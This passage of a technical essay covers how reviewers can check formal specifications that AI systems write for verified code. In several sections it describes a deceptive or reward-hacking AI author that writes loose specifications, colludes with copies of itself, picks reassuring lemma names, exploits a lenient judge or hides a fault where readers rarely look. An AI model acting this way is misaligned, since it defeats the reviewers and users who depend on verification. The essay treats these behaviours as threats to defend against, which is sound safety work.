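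The implementers apparently shared habits that determined most of their choices before they read anything. A reviewer can test for this by removing an important sentence from the request and giving the rest to two new sessions. If both still supply the missing requirement in the same form, the earlier agreement between authors was not evidence that they had understood the sentence. The test would need to be repeated a few times, because Grynets and colleagues also found large differences between identical runs.

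### Why disagreement is useful

If a requirement has only one right reading, two authors who disagree about it can't both be right. The share of cases on which they disagree therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates:

- P(the authors disagree) ≤ P(the first is wrong) + P(the second is wrong).

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two programs drawn from the same model, whose rate of disagreement is at most twice the error rate. Using this bound doesn't require knowing any correct answers. In Maji's experiment, two GPT-4.1-mini agents failed to agree on 40.7% of documents. If each document had one right formalisation, at least one of the agents must have been wrong on 20% or more of the documents.

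Valentin and colleagues also tested how well disagreement reveals wrong programs by having 16 models write ten programs for each task in two sets of Python problems. Disagreement among a model's ten programs revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which the model sometimes wrote a wrong program. Writing 50 programs per task raised that share by 8 percentage points. More programs don't help when a model makes the same mistake every time, because its programs all agree.

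Safety engineers have used disagreement in this way for decades. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs control the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects without determining which program is wrong, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to land safely. Similarly, on the railway around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turn red if two programs give different results, regardless of which is wrong.

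A reviewer can also respond safely by holding the work back and investigating. The disagreement usually involves a specific input, so the reviewer can ask the user whether an 18-year-old may take part in the trial, rather than asking them to read two Dafny predicates. The answer settles that case, and the user may realise that the request was unclear. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends looking for such ambiguities deliberately by giving a specification to two engineers or two models and comparing how their programs behave.

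Some disagreements are harmless, for example when the user would accept either output. A proof can also fail when the authors agree, so the reviewer should look for an input on which they differ before treating the failure as a disagreement.

The reviewer should record disagreements before anyone tries to repair them. If the implementer can revise its program until it matches the specification, passing the check later shows only that the implementer followed the specifier. The files no longer contain the original difference, which might have exposed a misreading. Maji avoided this problem by allowing only one attempt per document.

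### Choosing the second author

How much a second author helps depends on what could be wrong with the first. The last three columns of the table cover the kinds of first author described earlier, and each cell shows the protection the reviewer gains.

| Who writes the specification | Cost | First author makes mistakes | First author was rewarded for passing | First author wants a bad program accepted |
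|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model in a new session | Lowest | Catches mistakes that vary between sessions | Little, if both sessions have learned to write loose specifications | Very little |
| Another model from the same developer | Low | Catches somewhat more | Some, if its training differed | Little |
| Another developer's model | Low | Catches more, but shared misreadings remain | More | Some, if the first author can't influence it |
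| A person | Highest | Probably catches the most | Strong | Strongest, but the person can leave gaps |

Cost used to be the main objection to this kind of duplication. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that writing N independent versions costs about N times as much as writing one. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment spent an average of about 48 hours each on reading, design and debugging, while Maji's 3,494 model requests cost about $5 in total. The strongest models cost more, but a second machine-written specification is still likely to be cheap compared with an engineer's time.

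A new session with the same model is worth using because it takes little effort, even though it misses many shared errors. Amazon Web Services does something similar in Automated Reasoning checks, a public service that compares statements with written policies and, according to *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, performs several redundant formalisations. Another developer's model, where available, will usually be a better choice. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures were much less similar in some pairs of models than in others, so a reviewer who regularly uses two models could test several pairs on past work with known answers.

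Writing the specification and the program in separate sessions isn't enough if developers reward both authors when the verifier accepts the program. Each author can learn, without communicating with the other, that a loose specification makes acceptance more likely. The specifier's reward should therefore not depend on whether the program passes.

If the first author is trying to get a bad program accepted, a second copy of the same model may have the same aim. The two copies might leave out the same rare case without communicating, because they are likely to think of the same place to hide a fault. Another developer's model is less likely to cooperate, but it must get the request directly from the user, because a summary from the first author could leave out the requirement that the first author's program violates. The first author should also finish its program before it can read the specification.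 Otherwise, it could look for a gap in the specification and put the fault there.

A person is the most independent choice, though people share mistakes too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Forecasting differs from writing specifications, but the gap suggests that a person's reading would add more than a third or fourth model's. A reviewer with little time could write only the most important requirements and leave the rest to models.

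The second author can also be a rule-based program. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's translation of an English sentence into logic. The system applies grammatical rules to derive a set of possible meanings for the sentence, then uses a solver to check whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If the rules don't cover the sentence or the solver can't decide, the system gives no verdict. Its mistakes should have little in common with a language model's, because it derives its formulas from grammatical rules.

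## Comparing the specification with what the user asked for

A certificate of strength shows that a specification allows only one output, but that output may not be the one the user wanted. For example, the earlier request to "remove duplicates" could turn [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. In Python, each reading has its own postcondition:

```
# KeepOne: keep the first copy of each value
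result == [x for i, x in enumerate(numbers)
           if x not in numbers[:i]]

# DropAll: keep only the values that occur once
result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

Both postconditions are strong, and they agree on every list without repeats. The two lines of code don't show which one the user meant.

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning a person's informal wishes into statements that software can check. He distinguishes it from autoformalization, which translates a complete text into logic. A short request is incomplete, so whoever formalizes it must make some of the decisions. Lahiri says a model typically answers this request with a one-line program that keeps one copy of each value, which is wrong for a user who meant `DropAll`.

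Lahiri's own postcondition for the `DropAll` reading rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], but like the earlier `FindEvenNumbers` contract, it does not specify the order of the elements or the number of copies of each.

### Translating the specification back into English

In back-translation, a model describes the formal statement in ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the description with the request. claimcheck is an open tool that does this for Dafny lemmas, which are statements with proofs that Dafny checks. According to fernanda, in *New open tool*, a developer called Nada built it during a hackathon. Socket's *claimcheck* page, on a site that lists software packages, describes the default procedure:

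1. Someone supplies a list of requirements and names the lemma that is supposed to cover each one.
2. Claude Haiku translates the lemmas into English without seeing the requirements.
3. Claude Sonnet compares each translation with its requirement.
4. The tool marks each pair as confirmed or disputed.

The earlier sorting contract that doesn't check how often values occur shows why the translator shouldn't see the requirement. An accurate translation would be "the output is in ascending order and contains the same set of values as the input". The comparing model could then notice that "the same set of values" allows the output to omit duplicates. If the translator knew the user wanted a sorted list, it might write "the output is the sorted input", which would hide the problem.

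The lemma's name can give away the requirement too. In one of Socket's examples, the requirement is "The counter value is always non-negative" and the lemma is:

```
lemma CounterNonNegative(m: int)
  requires Inv(m)
  ensures m >= 0
{}
```

A translator that sees this name could guess the requirement without reading the rest. An author trying to get a bad program accepted could choose a reassuring name for a weak lemma. A reviewer should therefore replace the names and remove the comments before translation. The translator also needs the definition of `Inv`, because the lemma is vacuous if no number satisfies `Inv`.

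The tool's developers tested it on 36 pairs from five small projects. Eight of the lemmas were deliberately bad. Some, for example, were always true, and others covered too few cases. I added the last row of the table for comparison.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate translation and comparison | 104 of 108 (three runs) | 96.3% |
| One prompt that asks for a translation, then a comparison | 31 of 36 | 86.1% |
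| Claude Code, with everything visible at once | 25 of 36 | 69.4% |
| Confirming every pair without checking | 28 of 36 | 77.8% |

Claude Code did worse than a checker that confirms everything would. The default procedure did much better, but its overall accuracy doesn't show how many bad lemmas it caught. The three runs included 24 checks of bad lemmas, so if all four of the procedure's mistakes were on those checks, it caught the bad lemma in the other 20.

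Socket credits the result to hiding the requirement from the translator, but the methods also used different models and prompts, and only the default procedure handled the pairs in batches. *claimcheck* (2026), a paper of the same name, cites an experiment with the opposite result. On Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled, back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for a model that was given both the request and the formal statement. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Translation can lose details that a direct comparison would keep. Since both checks take little compute, a reviewer can run both and investigate any case where the results differ.

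The paper also warns that most test sets for these checks contain correct specifications and deliberately damaged copies. A checker can score well on them by detecting signs of editing, which wouldn't appear in a specification that is wrong because the model misread the request.

Similar problems occur in translation between human languages. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) reviews studies in which a bad translation turned into perfect English when translated back, and in which seeing a back-translation made 52 users more confident but did not improve their translations. In another study it cites, back-translation gave people who spoke only English the largest improvement in deciding whether a Spanish translation was fit to share.

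*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) compares formulas instead of relying only on a comparison of English texts. A model translates the request into a formula, the formula into English, and the English into a second formula. The method then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. This can reveal a detail lost in translation, but not a misreading in the first step. If the model reads "remove duplicates" as `KeepOne`, it can describe `KeepOne` accurately and then produce `KeepOne` again. The paper therefore treats agreement between the formulas as necessary but not sufficient.

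The plain-English description used in the comparison must also come from the user. Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck*, a related tool, compares a function's formal contract with a plain-English contract written beside it. If an AI system wrote both contracts, a match shows only that they agree with each other.

### Checking the description, specification and program together

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) also includes the program in the comparison. Dafny first checks that the program meets its specification. GPT-4 then recreates each item in the second column of this table from the matching item in the first, and Clover compares the new version with the original.

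| Starting from | GPT-4 recreates | Method of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Program | Run both on five inputs |
| Description | Program | Run both on five inputs |
| Description | Specification | Dafny tries to prove them equivalent |
| Specification | Description | GPT-4 compares the texts |
| Program | Description | GPT-4 compares the texts |

Clover accepts the work only if all six checks pass. Sun and colleagues tested it on 60 textbook-level Dafny programs and four faulty versions of each. Dafny alone would have accepted every faulty version. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) and none of the 240 faulty versions. When it could try each check up to ten times and needed only one success, it accepted 52 correct programs (87%) and still no faulty ones. These results come from GPT-4 in 2024, so they are mainly of historical interest.

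The text comparisons were the weakest part. With one attempt, the check that recreates the description from the specification rejected 40% to 70% of the faulty versions, depending on the kind of fault. With ten attempts, it rejected only 7% of the versions in which both the description and the specification were too weak. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information unless the texts contradicted each other. Comparing two specifications with Dafny was much stricter, so a formal comparison is preferable where possible.

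Clover's test set didn't include cases where all three items were wrong in the same way, but a single AI author can easily produce one. Suppose the user wants `DropAll`, and the author misreads the request and writes:

- a description: "return one copy of each value, in order of first appearance"
- a specification: the `KeepOne` postcondition
- a program: one that keeps the first copy of each value

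All six of Clover's checks can pass even if the program returns [1, 2, 3, 4] when the user wanted [1, 3, 4], because the program meets the specification, and the program, specification and description each contain enough information to recreate the others. Using the user's original words as the description would help only if GPT-4 read them differently from the author. Clover also assumes that the description determines a single result for every input, but "remove duplicates" allows more than one.

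Mirchev, Costea and colleagues (2024), in *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models*, describe a tool called ProofRover that repairs disagreements between the program, specification and tests. In one example, a model wrote a program to find the first odd number in an array. The program returns −1 if there is no odd number, but the specification requires the result always to be the position of one. ProofRover keeps what the program and specification agree on and changes the rest. Here, it weakens one clause of the specification to:

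```
ensures 0 <= odd < arr.Length ==> arr[odd] % 2 != 0
```

The AI system adds the same condition, that the result is a position in the array, to the clause that requires all earlier numbers to be even. The program now verifies, but the specification would also allow it to return −1 for [2, 3, 4], because neither clause applies to that result.

Mirchev and colleagues point out that replacing the postconditions with `ensures true` would also remove the disagreement. To prevent such repairs, ProofRover lets the developer mark tests as trusted. A test that requires a non-negative result for [2, 3, 4] rules out `ensures true` and would also expose the gap in the weakened specification.

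A trusted test can also make the specification and program worse if its expected result is wrong. Mirchev and colleagues show that when a trusted test requires −3 for the array [2, 2, 4], ProofRover changes both the specification and the program so that the result is minus the array's length whenever the array has no odd number. Developers should therefore trust a test only if its expected result came from the user. Once the specification, program and tests agree, ProofRover translates the specification back into English so the developer can inspect it.

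### Asking the user about a concrete example

A concrete input can reveal a difference between a specification and the user's requirement that is missing from an English description of the specification. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a Java method that inserts an element into a list. The requirement is that the element is then at the chosen position. One candidate specification tests this in a way that crashes if the element is `null`, Java's value for "no object". Its back-translation into English contains only the condition that the element at that position equals the inserted one, and a model gave its match with the requirement a perfect score.

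Liu and colleagues' tool, Monty, found that inserting `null` distinguishes this candidate from a correct one. It can then ask the user what should happen in that case. Monty looks for the most likely specification that the program meets and the most likely one that it violates, because assuming that the program is right could hide its bugs. With a small model, Monty raised the share of correct answers from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks. In these experiments, software with access to the correct specification answered the questions.

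TiCoder, a tool described by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, chooses its questions by comparing several programs. A model writes candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. For each test, it calculates:

- score = the smaller of the numbers of programs that pass and fail, divided by the larger.

Suppose six of ten candidates keep one copy of each repeated value and the other four remove every copy. If a test expects [1, 2, 3, 4] for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], six candidates pass and four fail, so the test scores 4/6, or 0.67. A test on [1, 2, 3] scores 0 because every candidate passes. TiCoder therefore shows the user the first test. If the user accepts the expected result, TiCoder discards the four candidates that fail, and if the user rejects it, TiCoder discards the six that pass. The user can also say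 that the input is invalid.

The same approach works for specifications. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) generates examples from competing specifications, so that the user's answers about the examples leave at most one specification.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people, six from industry and nine from academia. Each person did three tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five suggested programs, only one of them correct. One assistant just showed the programs. The other two first asked the participant about two tests and removed the programs that didn't fit the answers.

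| Measure | No questions | Accept or reject a result | Supply the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement in correctness was statistically significant only for the assistant that asked people to accept or reject a result. Both assistants that asked questions significantly reduced the reported workload, but the differences in time weren't significant.

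People found it harder to supply a result than to judge a proposed one, especially for edge cases. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result accepted it, but half of those who had to supply a result gave 3. A wrong answer like this makes TiCoder discard the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question. They also warn that people might have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. Showing both results side by side would avoid favouring either.

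Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, ask multiple-choice questions about a whole class of inputs. For the duplicates example, a question could be:

> If a value occurs more than once, how many copies should the result contain?
> (a) One
> (b) None

Each option corresponds to a contract. The options share a precondition, that some value occurs more than once, but have different postconditions. Every candidate program must fit exactly one option. To measure how useful a question is, Barnaby and colleagues calculate the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would remove:

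- usefulness = 1 − (candidates that fit the most popular option ÷ all candidates).

With six candidates for (a) and four for (b), this is 1 − 6/10, so either answer removes at least 40% of the candidates. The tool, Socrates, balances this against how complicated the question would be.

In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% of questions that asked for the output on a particular input. Both kinds of question took them about the same time overall. The difference in accuracy was large for image editing (88.2% against 57.9%) and smaller for tables (93.8% against 86.7%). The inputs were tables, structured data and photographs, which take more effort to label than a list of five numbers, so asking for the output on a particular input may work better for simple functions.

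Socrates also relies on a kind of back-translation, in which GPT-4o turns the logical options into English. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of mistranslation negligible because the formulas use a small, fixed vocabulary. The risk may not be negligible for a longer contract that defines its own terms.

### Finding ambiguities before asking

If every candidate is based on the same interpretation of the request, these methods produce no questions, and the user never learns that the request had another meaning. Comparing several attempts by one model can still reveal some ambiguities. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) formalised each of 64 requirements for a haemodialysis machine five times and used a solver to compare the results. The solver flagged 12 requirements as having more than one reading. In one case, two requirements set alarm thresholds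 for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200 mL/min.

After clarification, all the formalisations matched. This shows that the new wording has a consistent reading, but someone who knows the machine still has to confirm that it puts 200 in the right range.

A majority vote among the formalisations would hide such questions. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a task that takes two words as input, where the request doesn't say what to do if the second word is empty. The paper compared specifications produced using two languages. With one language, most specifications returned true for an empty second word, and with the other, most returned false. Either group alone would have looked like strong agreement on one answer. The disagreement between the groups gives the reviewer a specific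 question to ask the user.

Even when every candidate agrees, a reviewer can also ask the user about likely edge cases, such as an empty list, repeated values, a tie, or a number exactly on a limit. The user can then correct a misreading that all the candidates share.

### How far a model can answer for the user

A model can help find possible mismatches between a request and a specification. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), people reviewed 67 Lean statements that model judges had rejected as unfaithful to their source, and confirmed 54 as translation errors. The other 13 involved mistakes by the judges or problems in the source statements, including ambiguity. A rejection is therefore worth investigating, but these figures don't show how many wrong translations the judges accepted.

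Choosing between two reasonable readings is different, because the request may not contain the answer. A model can guess from the surrounding code or from what people usually want, and for "remove duplicates" it would probably choose `KeepOne`. That guess may be right for most users, but it isn't evidence of what this user meant.

Even good answers from the user don't guarantee a good specification. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 ask questions about 189 tasks before a model wrote the Lean specification. Another copy of Sonnet answered as the developer, with access to the correct specification and tests. The best result came with GPT-5.6 as the writer and up to ten questions per task, where asking questions raised the share of tasks with a correct specification by 6.3 percentage points, to 65.6%. When Sonnet both asked the questions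 and wrote the specification, it solved slightly fewer tasks than it did without asking.

A model can lose information from a user's answer when it writes the specification, so the reviewer should keep each answer as a test. For example, if the user chooses [1, 3, 4] as the output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the final specification must accept that output and reject [1, 2, 3, 4] for the same input.

Studies with real people are also limited because participants usually learn the intended behaviour from the researchers. In *ClarifyGPT* (2023), for example, participants could see test cases and their expected results while they answered a model's questions. Real users may not have thought about an edge case until someone asks, and may need time to decide.

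If the judge misreads the request in the same way as the author, it will confirm that "keep one copy of each value" matches "remove duplicates", so its approval provides almost no evidence that the specification is right. Choosing a judge from another developer helps only partly, as it does with a second author.

Some mistakes recur even when the request is clear. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models repeatedly misused "if … then" when formalising one requirement. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its condition is false, so the models' formulas could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Because the formulas looked like a familiar, correct pattern, a judge with the same weakness could easily approve them.

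A judge's approval means even less if the author was rewarded for getting it, because the author may have learned to write specifications that the judge reads too generously. An author trying to get a bad program accepted could also exploit a judge's tendency to overlook omissions, or propose only questions about cases its program handles correctly. The reviewer should therefore have another system choose the questions and ask the user directly. The author should not summarise the request or the answers.

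## How far people can review specifications

If only the user can confirm a specification, a person has to read it, or at least enough of it to ask the right questions. A common argument for formal verification is that this takes little time, because people need to read only the specification, which is short, however long the program and the proof are. The argument is strongest in mathematics, where the statement of a theorem can fit on one line.

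### A one-line theorem with 17 million lines of proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the argument as Lean code instead of a conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge concedes in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

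That is too much for anyone to read, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. The statement is far shorter. On a list of problems in Lean from the American Institute of Mathematics, it takes one line, `theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. The last word refers to a definition in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Slightly simplified, it is:

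```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof a day after the announcement, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's existing definition, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled every file and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran two proof checkers, one of which accepted the proof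 in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three.

A reviewer would run these same first checks on a small program, and nobody had to follow the proof to run them. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Mathematicians still want to understand it, but someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true doesn't have to wait until they do.

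### The definitions behind the line

The theorem means what mathematicians expect only if `riemannZeta` really is the zeta function. Suppose someone replaced Mathlib's definition with this one:

```
def riemannZeta (s : ℂ) : ℂ := 1
```

This function is never zero, so the hypothesis would hold vacuously and a proof would take a line or two. The theorem's statement would look exactly the same. A reader therefore has to look up every name in the statement, then every name in those definitions, until only trusted names remain.

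Some of those definitions are surprising. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns it one there. This causes no problem here because the hypothesis excludes s = 1.

*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) has a similar case. A powerful number is one in which every prime factor occurs at least twice, such as 72, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3. The conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. Under the formal definition, 0 and 1 also count as powerful, because Lean lists no prime factors for either. This convention can't create a false counterexample, because any run of three that starts at 0 or 1 includes 2, which isn't powerful. But a reader has to notice the convention and work that out.

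There are good reasons to trust Mathlib's zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they and others built this part of the library and used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers. Each familiar theorem that follows from a definition is evidence that the definition is right. Many of those proofs would fail if a constant function replaced zeta. Sutherland added to this evidence by checking whether Alpöge's result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

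A definition that an AI system wrote last week for a single proof has no such history, so the reader has to judge it from its text alone.

Reviewers also need to check a theorem's scope against its name. Alpöge's files include a version of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis. According to unwire.hk, it covers Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider class of functions that some versions of the conjecture cover.

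### Proofs that missed the intended problem

AI systems have proved formal statements that were easier than the problems they were meant to represent. Several cases come from the Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked on a Lean forum whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

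In Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who had run Aristotle, describes the formal statement as faithful to the conjecture on the Erdős problems website, or slightly stronger. The flaw was in the English wording, because Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in two of the three papers where he stated the problem. Terence Tao explained that without that hypothesis, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known result. Aristotle had solved this weaker version within hours.

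A reviewer who compared the Lean statement with the website would have found no discrepancy. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have had to know what Erdős had wanted to ask, or wonder why an old problem was suddenly easy.

According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 that exploited an error in the formal statement. The flaw in problem 728 was its vague wording. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the first AI proof settled one reading, and that nobody was sure Erdős had meant that one. Aristotle produced another formal proof two days later, and mathematicians then considered the problem solved.

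All of these statements are short, and specialists were paying close attention to them. Most software specifications are longer and have fewer readers.

### Signal's encryption code

Mathematicians have spent centuries settling their definitions. But as the journalist Cade Metz points out, someone has to write down how an application should behave before anyone can verify it, and designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

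The largest recent example is AlphaProof Code, a system that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026. DeepMind used it to verify core cryptographic code in libsignal, a library used by the messaging app Signal. The team worked on the code as compiled for a common type of processor, so it had to formalise not only the security that Signal should provide but also the processor's instructions, its memory and the behaviour of Linux processes.

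ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes how researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and how human experts reviewed every specification. Agents based on Google's Gemini then wrote the proofs. The agents also went through the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to look at. The project took four weeks.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean code about the protocol and 5.3 million about the compiled program. People didn't have to read most of this code, but according to Libnanews' *Signal* (2026), the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that someone has to trust.

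The trusted text is only about 1/250 the length of the proofs, but it is still a lot to read. At a hypothetical rate of 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the project took.

The DeepMind researchers similarly concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and said they had put most of their effort into specifications. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that one of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be setting the test for its own work.

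The team also tested the specifications by putting two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. The system proved both versions insecure. These versions are in effect mutants made from real mistakes, and they show that the specifications rule out those two faults, though two is a small number for 26,000 lines.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that DeepMind's work also went faster because the Signal Foundation had already verified some parts of the code. Many projects won't have that help.

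Other projects divide the work in much the same way. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes using 237,000 lines of Lean to verify 16,700 lines of Rust from SymCrypt, a cryptographic library. Agents wrote proofs without supervision. They also helped formalise the published cryptographic standards, but experts still had to design and review that work.

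### A short theorem that takes careful reading

A software specification can be hard to read even when it is short. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic code into Lean and had AI systems prove some theorems about it. One function decides how far to shrink the data in each round of a protocol. An AI system called Aleph proved this theorem about it, shown here with shorter names:

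```
theorem arity_respects_target_distance
    (current target cap result : USize64)
    (h_gt : current > target)
    (h : logArity current none target cap = .ok result) :
    result ≤ current - target
```

The theorem is narrower than its name, which suggests that the function never shrinks the data beyond the target size. It covers only rounds without a next input, because it sets the function's second argument, the size of any next input, to `none`. The hypothesis `h` also requires the call to succeed, so a function that always failed would satisfy the theorem. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy it too.

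Klaus and colleagues present the theorem as one of two bounds the protocol needs, not as a full specification, so this is not a mistake on their part. But a reviewer who relied on the theorem's name could easily approve it as a stronger claim than it is. The important detail is one word in the middle of the fourth line.

### Errors that experts left in

Experts make mistakes of this kind when they write specifications, and other experts can overlook them for a long time. libcrux is a cryptographic library developed with formal verification. In 2026, Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography, claimed in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* that it had found two errors in the library's specification of ML-KEM. ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, and it is meant to resist quantum computers.

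One error is in a function that decompresses numbers. ML-KEM saves space by storing a number between 0 and 3,328 in only d bits, then later calculates an approximation of the original. When a program divides by N and wants the nearest whole number, it can add N/2 before dividing and then round down. Decompression divides by 2^d, so it should add half of that:

- the standard: (3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) ÷ 2^d, rounded down
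- libcrux's specification: (3329 × x + 1664) ÷ 2^d, rounded down

The number 1,664 is right for compression, which divides by 3,329. Someone apparently copied it from the function above. With d = 1, the specification turns 0 into 832 instead of 0.

Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for five values of d. This is overstated, because both formulas map 0 to 0 when d = 11. The error the firm reports is still real, at least in the code it reproduces.

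The other error involves a mathematical transform that speeds up polynomial multiplication. After multiplying, the program has to reverse the transform before it adds anything else. The specification leaves out this step in one of the two places where encryption needs it, but includes it correctly two lines earlier and in the decryption section.

In both cases the program was correct and the specification was wrong, so an attempt to prove they matched should have failed. According to the firm, the developer's build settings made the verifier accept that part without proof, although the project's documentation listed it as fully verified. Both errors date from the first version of the file, which the developer's chief research scientist wrote in August 2024.

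The two companies were already in a public dispute, and these findings come from one side of it. Before the firm published them, the developer had replied to earlier criticism by saying that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that it would be very interested to hear of any. The documentation listed the code as verified, so it is hard to defend that statement by arguing that code with its proofs switched off doesn't count as verified.

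A reader could in principle find the wrong number in libcrux's specification by checking each line against the standard. IronFleet's specification contained nothing wrong but lacked an exactly-once requirement, as Fonseca and colleagues showed in 2017, so a reader had to think of that requirement to notice it was missing.

AI authors make both kinds of mistake. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a language for high-reliability programs. One encoder passed verification although it was correct for only one of the settings it was meant to support. A function that derives cryptographic keys passed every proof with values in the wrong order.

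### How much a careful reader misses

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann measured how well people read specifications. They showed 62 people, some trained in formal methods, rules for a player in a game of capture the flag. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for describing behaviour over time. Participants had to decide whether a player who followed the rules would stay safe and complete the task. On average, they were right only 45% of the time. They tended to accept the rules, so they did worse on bad rules than on good ones. Many were also overconfident, especially those who knew formal methods.

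Temporal logic is harder to follow than a Dafny contract for a sorting function, so the 45% figure is not an estimate for the specifications discussed here. People's tendency to accept specifications is more worrying, because a reviewer's main job is to reject bad ones. People did much better on the simpler Dafny tasks described earlier, though they still labelled some weak specifications as strong.

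Even a very good reader will miss defects in a long specification. Suppose a reader finds each defect with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of finding all of five defects is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A text of 26,000 lines with one defect per 1,000 lines would have 26 defects. The reader would find about 23 of them on average, but would find all 26 only about 6% of the time.

A second reader helps, by an amount that depends on how much the two have in common. With five defects, a second reader who is just as good and entirely independent raises the chance that at least one of them finds each defect to 95%. If the second reader finds only half of what the first one misses, the figure is 77%. (The same problem arises with separate authors, who also agreed less often as the text became more complicated.)

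These calculations assume that defects are accidental. An author trying to get a bad program accepted needs only one defect, and can put it where readers are least likely to look, such as in a constant in a helper function that resembles ten others. Extra pages also help the author, because readers can give each page less attention.

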